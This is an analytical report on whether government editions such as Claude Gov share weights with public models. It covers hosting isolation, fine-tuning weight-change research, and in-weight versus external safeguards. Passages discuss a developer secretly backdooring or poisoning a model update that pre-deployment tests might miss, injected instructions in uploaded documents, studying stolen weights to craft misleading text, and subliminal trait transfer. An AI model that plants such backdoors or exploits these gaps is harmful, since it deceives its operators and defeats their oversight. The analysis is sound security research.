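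Even if Anthropic's account of Claude Gov is entirely accurate, someone could still argue that governments basically use the public model, because a fine-tuned Claude is still mostly Claude. Claude Gov's general knowledge of law, chemistry or programming would have come largely from its parent model's pretraining, and a thief with the parent's weights would have that too.

Anthropic's language fits this reply. It called the model a "version of Claude". The improvements it claimed in 2025 are differences of degree, since it said the models refuse "less", have "greater" understanding and show "enhanced" proficiency. It put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

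Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also seems to have treated the company's knowledge of Claude as relevant to the department's models. In a January 2026 email to Michael, quoted by the Northern District court, he defended the company's proposed limits on military use by citing Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, so this understanding must have come mostly from its own training and testing. Some of it may have come from tests of Claude Gov itself, which would weaken the inference.

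The best answer to the objection is that "mostly the same" could be accurate about the models' weights but misleading about their behavior. Anthropic says it changed Claude Gov in the areas where its customers were dissatisfied. Studying the public model could therefore give someone the wrong idea of which military requests Claude Gov refuses, because Anthropic deliberately changed those refusals. It might still show them a great deal about how Claude Gov writes code or summarizes a long report.

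Both sides can agree that a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's general abilities but may not keep its refusals. They disagree about other traits, such as whether a weakness found in the parent can also be exploited in the fine-tuned model. That depends on how much the fine-tuning changed, and Anthropic's descriptions don't cover this.

Claude Gov also doesn't establish what other companies do. At least one frontier developer thought a special government model was worth making, but its customers did classified work and the existing model refused too much of it. An office that wants help with a logistics spreadsheet has very different needs.

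### Claude Gov after the Pentagon's withdrawal

The Defense Department says it no longer uses Claude Gov or any other Anthropic product. On 5 October 2026 an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", in a report MyJoyOnline carried as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The department gave MeriTalk the same statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

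The withdrawal took longer than planned. Hegseth had set a six-month deadline in February, and on 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He also said that all the Maven work had moved months earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the BBC's reporting. Its sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using Claude a week before the October statement, including in military operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defense official, told the BBC that this integration would have made Claude hard to remove quickly.

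In March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. The October statement covers only use, not removal, so copies of Claude Gov may still be on the department's systems. The Northern District court accepted that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed there.

A quick return looks unlikely. Anthropic lost in the appeals court and asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In November, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported that the Pentagon still designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation covers the Defense Department's systems and contracts. It is unclear whether national security agencies outside the department still run Claude Gov.

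Use of Claude for Government, the civilian product, has meanwhile grown. Business Today reported a new agreement with GSA on 27 October that gives public bodies a 40 percent discount on usage of Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and Anthropic's API. Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February. The article's list of products doesn't include Claude Gov, so these figures don't show that it has recovered.

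The civilian product also includes newer commercial models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 in Google's guide. It is unclear which of them, if any, have a Claude Gov version.

Anthropic announced Mythos, a powerful model, in April 2026. It launched the model through a program for defensive cybersecurity and extended access to government partners. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute. The Northern District court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, but it did not describe a special government version. An agency can therefore have different weights from the public because it got a new model earlier, even if the developer never trained that model for government work.

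## The case that isolation matters more than shared weights

The core of the argument that isolation matters more than shared weights is that stealing a model's weights doesn't give the thief access to the computers that run it. If an army runs the same model as the public, someone who steals the public weights has a copy of what the army uses. The thief can run, study and retrain that copy, but none of this changes the army's copy. The stolen file also holds no record of what officials have asked, because ordinary use doesn't alter a model's weights. To read those conversations or tamper with the model in service, the thief would have to break in a second time, at a cloud company, an agency or a contractor.

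How hard this would be depends on who runs the government's copy and who can log in to it. American agencies get frontier models in roughly three ways.

### Three hosting patterns

Gemini for Government and Claude for Government both run in a marked-off part of Google's commercial cloud. An agency's administrators set up the product and decide which employees may use it. When an employee types a request, Google's computers run the model. Google must therefore hold a working copy of the weights, including Claude's, and the agency never receives one. A new version needs very little work from the agency because Google adds it to the service, the model inherits the cloud's existing approval, and users can pick it from a list.

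A separate government cloud region, such as Azure Government, separates official users from public users more fully. When an agency installs ChatGPT Gov there, Microsoft runs a copy of the OpenAI-trained model in the government region, and the agency runs the chat application that its staff log in to. Microsoft has to make each new model available in the government region separately, even if its public cloud has offered the same model for weeks. Agencies then have until the old model's retirement date to move their application to a newer model. ChatGPT Mil may work similarly, but OpenAI hasn't said who hosts it.

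Classified networks are usually air-gapped, meaning physically or logically cut off from the internet and from the developer's own network. Claude's route into the Defense Department's systems is the best documented, because of Anthropic's lawsuit. Anthropic hands the finished model to the department or to a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. The cloud provider and the department test the model before anyone may use it in operations. The contractor, its cloud provider or the department then runs the computers that hold the working copy of the weights, and only people with access to the classified environment can log in. Each new version goes through the same handover and tests.

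### What Anthropic can't do to a deployed Claude

The best evidence for isolation comes from a 2026 dispute in which the Defense Department argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied in a sworn declaration that this was possible. According to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), he wrote that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff can't log in to a department system to modify or disable a model. Anthropic could supply an update only with the government's approval. In April, the company told a federal appeals court that it couldn't manipulate Claude on classified military networks, Newsday reported.

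Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but its opponent in court didn't dispute it. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access" to its technology once it is in a national security system. The company can't read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records for the department's prompts. The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the lack of access didn't reflect distrust of its staff at the time.

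The court drew no conclusion about theft, and Anthropic's statements were also about sabotage, but a similar argument applies to theft. Anthropic has the exact weights of Claude Gov and the engineers who built it, yet it can't reach the department's copy. Having the weights therefore doesn't give any access to the running system. A thief with the public weights would have less than Anthropic has.

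The court's finding concerns Anthropic's own technical means, so it isn't evidence of how well a contractor's network would withstand a skilled intruder. But stolen weights contain neither a password nor a network connection. An intruder who had them would still need to find another way in, which would be about as hard as it would be without them.

The finding also covers only models in the Defense Department's systems. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene in real time, so when an agency uses it, someone outside the agency can affect the answers staff receive. Anthropic's account also doesn't necessarily apply to other developers. For instance, OpenAI's terms for classified work allow only cloud deployment, which may leave the company with a larger role.

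### The government's worry about updates

The government's side of the dispute began with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated 2 March 2026. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during the fighting. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases or back doors in what he called a black box.

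The government's worry that Anthropic would interfere during an operation didn't last. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates. The government then told the Northern District court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Its remaining fear was that Anthropic would secretly poison a new version before supplying it.

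This fear is more relevant to the isolation argument, because an update is a legitimate way through an air gap. Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a live account of the 30 July hearing, paraphrases the case for it made by James Harlow, a Justice Department lawyer. Harlow argued that the Department of War can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specification, but can't inspect a frontier model that way. He added that the department needs the latest models and has to install each one on its systems, which gives the developer a new chance each time to add a guardrail secretly.

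Judge Rita Lin asked whether drones were really so different, since any shipment could contain software that made them self-destruct. Harlow replied that AI models are so large and opaque that they differ even from traditional software. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, accepted that the developer has privileged access to its model and that the model is perhaps more opaque than other products, but said this was true of all frontier AI companies.

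Lin rejected the argument in the August order. The department tests each model before use, and it didn't contest that it controls when a new model goes into service. The government offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss a vulnerability that Anthropic had introduced. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

The government did better in the appeals court in Washington, where a different statute applied. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas found in his opinion that balancing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility. The summary includes no finding that Anthropic could reach a deployed model.

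The worry about updates is reasonable on engineering grounds. Tests with realistic prompts show how a model behaves on those prompts, and someone hiding a behavior would make it appear only in unusual circumstances. Lin's conclusion depended on what the government had failed to show, so it isn't evidence that the tests would catch a well-hidden change.

Isolation is therefore a better defence against copying than against tampering. Copying the developer's weights does not change the government's model. But an intruder who altered the developer's master copy before delivery might affect that model without entering the government's network, because the department would install the altered version itself. A developer whose security is poor enough to allow copying may also be at risk of tampering.

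### What accreditation and data isolation cover

IL5 accreditation adds some assurance about the service that hosts the model, including who can log in and how the operator protects stored data and detects break-ins. Frontier models also go through security testing before they join GenAI.mil. Military Times, citing a former defense official who spoke to Defense One, reports that this testing involves the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency. Defense One gave the length of ChatGPT's testing as "months". Military Times gave no results, so the length of the testing is a better guide to the effort involved than to how secure the platform is.

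OpenAI also promises that data on GenAI.mil stays isolated within the government environment and that it doesn't use this data to train its public or commercial models. The training promise matters if a public model is stolen. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training material, so a stolen copy might contain fragments of soldiers' conversations, but only if OpenAI had trained the model on them. OpenAI's statement is the main public evidence that it doesn't, and outsiders can't easily check it. The evidence for Claude Gov is stronger, because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts and so can't train on them.

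The isolation argument is mostly right about data. The most sensitive things about a military chatbot are probably its users' questions and the documents they give it, and a thief who has only the public weights gets neither.

### What users bring in from outside

Users of an isolated system still bring in material from elsewhere. ChatGPT Mil accepts uploaded files, and Military Times describes the platform as designed for document-heavy work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. A supply officer might upload a contractor's invoice or a message from a foreign army. Such text can mislead the model or contain instructions that it wrongly follows, so an outsider can influence the model without an account on GenAI.mil.

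Navy guidance allows users to upload controlled unclassified information to GenAI.mil but prohibits personally identifiable information and protected health information. This prohibition protects the people described in the documents, though it doesn't keep out documents written to mislead the model.

The amount of material can also be large. The Defense Department told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. This traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. People working that fast probably have less time to check where each source document came from.

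Classified networks have a version of the same problem. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic expected officials to use Claude Gov for intelligence analysis and threat assessment. Intelligence material can include intercepted messages and captured documents, some written by the adversaries the analysts are studying. Analysts bring this text onto the network on purpose, so an air gap can't keep it out.

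Isolation does limit what such text could achieve. A model on an air-gapped network can't send anything back to the author, who would have trouble finding out whether the text had worked. Lauren Kahn also told Scientific American that the Defense Department used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. A misled Claude would have given its user a wrong summary, which could still do serious harm if an officer acted on it.

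Shared weights make this problem worse. Someone with a stolen copy of the model could study how it reacts to different texts without sending anything to a monitored service. What they learn could still affect a system inside the isolated network, even if they never enter it. This is the main reason isolation can't make the overlap in weights irrelevant.

### Slower replacement

Isolation also slows down the arrival of new models. The table compares some dates for public products with those for government services.

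| Model or product | Public date | Government date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's own FedRAMP service | Released 9 July 2026 | Available 10 July 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 in Azure Government | Released 9 July 2026 | Available September 2026 | About 8 to 12 weeks |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Deployment announced 9 February 2026 | Opened 31 August 2026 | 203 days |
| Retirement of GPT-4o, May 2024 version, at Microsoft | October 2026 for some customers | Planned by 31 March 2026 | Government copy due to go about 6 months earlier |
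| Retirement of Gemini 3.7 Flash | Replaced in the Gemini API on 8 October 2026 | Still in the government guide afterwards | Unclear |

The GPT-5.6 rows are the most useful because they cover the same models from the same developer. Federal users of OpenAI's own service waited a day, while users of Microsoft's separate government region waited about two months or longer. Azure Government lagged on other models too. In mid-2026 its newest OpenAI chat model was GPT-5.1, although OpenAI's accredited service already offered GPT-5.5.

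The GenAI.mil row instead measures how long it took to put a new product on the platform. OpenAI announced the deployment in February, and by 16 June it expected to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The launch came about eight weeks after that. Security testing took some of the time, but it is unclear how much, or what caused the delay over the summer. Later updates may be much faster now that ChatGPT Mil has been approved.

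Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4o from its government service before its public one, while Google's government service may still run a model that the public API has replaced. The retirement dates therefore don't show that governments always keep old models longer.

The removal of Claude in 2026 is a rough test of how quickly agencies can remove a model. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that needed to phase it out, such as the Defense Department, six months. According to the Northern District court, GSA told agencies that day that it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared platform for trying AI models. The Office of Personnel Management also blocked access to Claude, and by the end of the following week the models were no longer available in the Treasury's systems.

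The Defense Department took more than seven months. Parloff reported that the department's lawyer told Lin in July that it would finish by 30 September. Isolation was only part of the reason it took so long, since Claude was embedded in Maven and Lin had suspended some of the measures in March. Replacing one Claude model with a newer one should also be easier than changing supplier. But it would still require the tests and the department's approval, and meanwhile a classified system might keep running a model whose weaknesses a thief was already studying.

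### More copies to protect

Each hosting site needs its own copy of the weights. OpenAI's models run on the company's own service, in Microsoft's public cloud and in Azure Government. Microsoft has also brought GPT-5.2 to its Secret cloud. Claude runs in Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Claude Gov has run on the platforms of defense contractors. Where these copies hold the same weights, a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy.

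A classified network is probably among the harder targets, so adding a copy there may raise the risk of theft only a little. But it gives more people and companies access to a file the developer wants to keep secret. If that copy is fine-tuned, a thief would get the government edition itself instead of the model it was built from.

The developer can't do much to protect such a copy. Anthropic has no access to the Defense Department's systems, so it can't check whether someone has copied Claude Gov, and it can't delete the model now that the department has stopped using it. It has to rely on the department and its contractors for both.

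## How far fine-tuning moves a model from its parent

The three positions first disagree over whether a fine-tuned government edition is a new model or a light edit of the public one. No developer has published the difference in weights between a government edition, including Claude Gov, and its public version. The evidence therefore comes from open models, where anyone can download the parent and the fine-tuned version and compare their weights. Most of these models are probably much smaller than the ones governments buy.

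### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another as the model processes text. For any one matrix, let W be the parent's version and W' the fine-tuned version. Then

W' = W + D

where D is the change that fine-tuning made, a table of the same shape. Someone who steals the parent has W but not D. If a government edition simply runs the public checkpoint, D is zero everywhere.

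In full fine-tuning, the developer trains every number in W. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains fewer numbers. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product (times a constant) is D. B is as tall as W but has only a few columns, and A is as wide as W but has only that same number of rows. This number, called the rank, limits how many independent patterns D can contain.

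Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each have 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, so training has to find 262,144 numbers, which is 0.39% of the full matrix. The reduction can be much larger across a whole model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reported 10,000 times fewer trained numbers than full fine-tuning.

Training has to find only 0.39% as many numbers as W contains, but a LoRA update can still shift every weight in W slightly, because multiplying B by A fills all 67 million positions in D. The developer can add D to W and save a complete new checkpoint, or keep B and A in a small separate file and load it alongside the original weights. In the second case, a government's computers could hold an exact copy of the public model plus that file.

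### Why a small change can have a large effect

For an input x, the fine-tuned matrix produces W'x = Wx + Dx. The term Dx can be tiny for most inputs and large for a few.

The simplest case is a D of rank 1. Such a matrix measures how far the input points in one direction, a, and adds that amount of another direction, b, to the output. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and columns and usually produces outputs about as long as its inputs. Its numbers are then typically around 0.011 in size. If a and b each have length 1, the numbers in D are around 0.00012, or about 1% of those in W. Adding D doesn't change the output for an input at right angles to a, but for an input along a, it adds a term about as long as the original output.

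A change of about 1% in the typical weight can therefore transform how a layer handles one kind of input without affecting the rest. If *a* represented "this text carries a classification marking", *b* could push the model towards answering instead of refusing. Real models rarely represent concepts this neatly, but fine-tuning can use the same arithmetic.

Small shifts also grow as the model writes, because it produces its answer one token at a time and each token influences those after it. If fine-tuning makes "I can't" slightly less likely than "Here is" as an opening, the whole answer can change.

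### How much information the change holds

In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested how far they could simplify D before a fine-tuned model lost what it had learned. They kept only the sign of each number in D and one shared size for each matrix, which takes one bit per weight instead of the usual 16. They then briefly adjusted those sizes so that the simplified model's outputs matched the original fine-tuned model's. Across 17 fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion weights, they found little loss of performance.

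The table shows their results for Meta's Llama 2-7B and its chat version. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10.

| Version | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 13.57 | Not given |
| Fine-tuned chat model | 22.74 | 6.56 |
| Parent plus one-bit D | 20.24 | 6.47 |
| Parent plus rank-16 approximation of D | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Parent plus rank-128 approximation of D | 11.83 | 5.85 |

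The one-bit version kept most of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the conversational skill, but the rank-16 version did worse at mathematics than the parent. So the change from full fine-tuning held much less information than the parent's weights, but it was spread over too many directions for a few to reproduce it. This doesn't rule out LoRA, which looks for a useful low-rank change from the start instead of cutting down a finished one. However, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that LoRA learns mathematics and programming significantly less well than full fine-tuning.

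This result supports the "light edit" view, since most of the information in the finished model comes from pretraining. But a thief who has stolen the parent can't guess the fine-tuning changes just because they are compressible. For a model with 70 billion weights, one bit per weight is still almost 9 gigabytes of information that the parent doesn't contain.

### How many weights change

The kind of training also affects D. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

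*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after two types of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the parent's weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

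The changed weights were scattered across nearly every matrix, and D had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank in the four models where Mukherjee and colleagues measured it. LoRA is almost the reverse, since it can change every weight but only in a few directions. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs with every weight frozen except the ones that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched the original fine-tuned models in at least 90% of their weights and performed as well or slightly better on average.

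Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected to how Mukherjee and colleagues counted changed weights. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the gap between neighbouring values is smaller for smaller weights. The gap is about 0.00006 near 0.01 but only about 0.000004 near 0.0005. Mukherjee and colleagues treated any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change, so they could miss real changes in very small weights.

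Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a tolerance that scales with the weight and a partly newer set of models. They found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The gap between the two methods remained, but for some models it was smaller than the first count suggested.

They also called the sparsity "a surface artifact", because reinforcement learning makes many adjustments that are too small to change a weight after rounding to bfloat16. When the researchers raised the learning rate, which makes each adjustment bigger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that a typical weight, starting in the middle of the range that rounds to one value, needs about 13 updates in the same direction before it rounds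 to the next.

Rounding matters less for the question of theft. If a government's computers run the rounded copy, any weight whose fine-tuning change disappeared in rounding is identical to the parent's.

Longer training seems to change more weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) tracked checkpoints during reinforcement learning and found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell. Figures from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. Two versions of NV-ProRL, a small model with an unusually long training run, kept 36% and 38% of their parent's weights unchanged, while three other models with the same parent kept 46% to 54%. Results for DeepSeek-R1-Zero suggest that the number of changed weights can't be calculated simply from the number of training steps, although the earlier study may overstate the share of that model's weights that stayed unchanged.

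These percentages don't measure how differently a model behaves from its parent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve hard problems by reasoning at length, though most of its weights didn't change. A supervised fine-tuning run could make small changes to nearly every weight and only slightly alter the model's tone.

### Tests for a shared parent

A statistical test can show whether two models share a parent, even if nearly every weight has changed. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that a developer could shuffle the internal units of many layers, along with their connections, without changing the model's behavior. If two models started from different random numbers, similar units should therefore be in the same positions only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with a close match in the other, then checks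 whether the paired units are in the same order. A strong match in order is extremely unlikely unless the models share an origin.

Researchers tested 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, comparing all 210 pairs to find which were related. The test detected all 69 related pairs. These included Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of its original training. The probability of such a match between those two models by chance was too small to represent in the computer's standard number format.

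The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B.

Models with related weights did not always behave similarly. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also compared the models' next-token predictions. By this measure, Llama 2 was further from CodeLlama, its own descendant fine-tuned for programming, than from two independently trained models. Supporters of both views can cite this result, because fine-tuning left the weights clearly related but made the predictions diverge.

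This kind of test needs both sets of weights, so outsiders can't run it on Claude Gov. A positive result would show only that the models are related, not how many of the parent's abilities or refusals remained.

### Subliminal learning

Training on a related model's output can also have a distinctive effect. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove any answer that could refer to the trait and fine-tune a "student" on the remaining numbers. The student then names owls as its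 favourite animal more often than a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from different random weights. In the formula, the teacher is W + D and the student starts at W. They theorize that imitating the teacher on almost any data pulls the student's weights towards D, because the same weights have the same functions in both models.

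Later studies support a weaker version of this claim. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, mostly using Pythia models with 160 million weights. They counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in that preference among those students, in percentage points.

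| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random start, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore did not require a shared origin, contrary to the first results, but a shared origin made it much more frequent and much stronger. The first row is closest to a government edition because its teacher is a fine-tuned version of the model the student starts from.

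In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, students could see the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, and they picked up the trait about as well from unrelated teachers as from related ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the number experiments. The researchers extracted a model's internal signal for each of 10 traits. Adding this signal helped the model predict trait-biased text mainly when the same model had written the text, so part of the signal seems to be specific to each model.

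Subliminal learning is also unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B but found a weaker effect in Google's Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning comes from LoRA and vanishes with full fine-tuning. That claim is too broad, because Tang and colleagues found the effect in Pythia with full fine-tuning, but it may hold for the larger models that Nief, Fu and colleagues studied.

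In these experiments, a small D had a large but selective effect. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen at rank 8 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with standing instructions that called the student ChatGPT. With the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 0.9% when the instructions called it Qwen. In other tests, a single direction in D reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64.

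### What would weaken the relation

Enough continued training can make a parent a poor guide to the fine-tuned model, but there is no known threshold, and the answer probably depends on the task. In one case, Llemma, the family relation was still detectable in the weights after further training equal to more than a third of the original, though the test didn't check whether behavior survived too. CodeLlama, which was fine-tuned further to make Llemma, shows that outputs can change a lot with less training.

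A model built on a different pretrained base shows no relation to the original in its weights, even early in training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Their tests found no relation between the two at any of four stages, up to 18 billion tokens. They also found none between Llama 2-70B and Llama 3.1-70B, two generations of the same company's product line. A shared brand name is therefore poor evidence of shared weights when the models belong to different generations.

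In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one's outputs. If the new model starts from random weights, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues count it as independent, because none of its weights come from the old one. But it may still acquire the old model's tendencies. In the probability-based experiments by Tang and colleagues, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A distilled government edition could therefore have entirely different weights from the public model and still behave like it in many ways.

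Developers can also cut down a large model before training it further. The tests traced individual layers of Meta's smaller Llama 3.2-3B back to Llama 3.1-8B, so removing parts of a model doesn't necessarily hide its origin.

### What can be inferred about Claude Gov

If Claude Gov is a fine-tuned Claude, as Anthropic's court complaint indicates, its weights are those of an earlier Claude plus the changes made by fine-tuning (W' = W + D). Judging by open models, Claude Gov's weights would very probably still be recognisably related to that Claude's, and most of the information in them would come from pretraining. "Light edit" is therefore the better description of the weights, unless Anthropic trained Claude Gov for an unusually long time.

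A government edition may behave differently from the public model it was trained from. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it fine-tuned its government models with LoRA, supervised examples, reinforcement learning or some mixture, or how much training it did. A small update could have reduced refusals. Improving the model's knowledge of uncommon dialects would probably have required many more examples, and if Anthropic did this through full supervised fine-tuning, nearly every weight may have changed.

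The parent may also be a model that the public never used. Anthropic could have made Claude Gov by further fine-tuning the finished public version or by separately fine-tuning the pretrained model. Anthropic's description of Claude Gov fits either possibility. In the second case, both versions share the pretrained model as a parent, and the difference between them is the change from fine-tuning the government version minus the change from fine-tuning the public one. A stolen copy of the public version would then contain refusal training that Claude Gov never had.

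The model's generation also matters, because Claude Gov's parent is unnamed and it is unclear which public Claude models share a pretraining run. A thief who stole the newest public Claude might have Claude Gov's parent, a sibling, or a model that shares no weights with it. Even if the thief had the parent, the size of D alone wouldn't show whether a particular weakness had survived the fine-tuning.

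## Which safeguards are in the weights and which run beside them

A thief who takes the public weights gets the refusals trained into them, but not the filters, monitors or contract terms. If a government edition shares those weights, the theft matters more when the edition relies on trained refusals alone than when it also has filters the thief has never seen. Developers differ a lot in which safeguards they train into the weights and which they keep outside them.

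### Claude and Claude Gov

The fullest public comparison is of Claude models, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described to what extent Claude Gov has the commercial model's three layers of protection.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | What a thief with the commercial weights gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably | Anthropic also trains this model, but so that it refuses less national security work | The commercial model's training |
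| Real-time detection | Safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts; Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't affect the model | Nothing |
| Usage policy | Users agree not to use Claude for applications that Anthropic considers it unfit or unready for | Fewer restrictions: the policy permits foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Nothing, though litigation has made parts of the defense policy public |

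On commercial Claude, the model may refuse a harmful request or a separate safeguard may block it, but on Claude Gov only the model's refusal can stop an answer. The monitor's risk scores could still help someone investigate misuse afterwards. It is unclear who reads the scores. Anthropic can't, so it is presumably the Defense Department or a contractor.

The usage policy and the model's training don't have to match. Permission for offensive cyber operations, for example, is of little use if the model has been trained to refuse such work. Anthropic therefore had a reason to adjust the training along with the contract, but it is unclear whether it did so for every use the policy permits.

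The policy may also ban uses that the model was not trained to refuse. In its complaint, Anthropic said it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic may not know how reliably Claude Gov would refuse such requests or carry them out. The two bans that caused the dispute with the department could exist mainly in the written policy.

### OpenAI's terms for classified work

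OpenAI's February 2026 terms for classified work rely more on safeguards that run beside the model. The department can use the models only in the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety stack, including classifiers. OpenAI staff with security clearances take part. OpenAI doesn't supply "guardrails-off" models.

The cloud requirement supports the other safeguards. In a cloud deployment, every request can pass through a classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers into categories such as ordinary and suspicious. Someone with a copy of the model on a laptop or a drone could run it without any classifier. Cleared staff can potentially review what the classifiers flag, even when the material is secret.

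Anthropic had nothing comparable on Claude Gov, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's classifiers can block an answer or only flag it for someone to check later.

OpenAI's promise about "guardrails-off" models concerns the weights. It presumably means that the company's models on classified networks still have refusal training, but OpenAI could keep it with a model that refuses much less than public ChatGPT. If the refusal training is the same as in the public model, someone with stolen weights of the public model could study that training closely but would learn nothing about the classifiers.

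Anthropic's Dario Amodei criticized this arrangement in an internal memo that The Information published. He called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He was not a neutral critic, since according to the Northern District court he wrote the memo hours after the department had said it would cut ties with Anthropic, as OpenAI was announcing its own deal.

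Classifiers may still be of limited use here, because whether surveillance is lawful often depends on facts outside the conversation, such as the nationality of the people on a list or the legal authority under which an agency collected it. A classifier given only the request and the answer may have no way to tell. It should do better with requests that are dangerous whoever makes them.

OpenAI also reportedly loosened its usual restrictions for GenAI.mil. The change could be in the usage policy, the filters or the training, and only a change in training would make the weights different. The usage policy is the most likely place, given Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "any lawful use" order. It is unclear how strict ChatGPT Mil's safeguards are compared with public ChatGPT's.

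### Model Armor at IL4

Accreditation can also determine which safeguards an office has. Google's Model Armor filter, which screens a model's prompts and answers, is approved at FedRAMP High but not yet at IL4.

Google Cloud's administrator guide has instructions for defense customers at IL4 to turn the filter off by removing its settings from each application and then disabling the service. But Google also leaves the decision to disable unauthorized features partly to the agency's risk assessment, so some offices may have kept the filter on.

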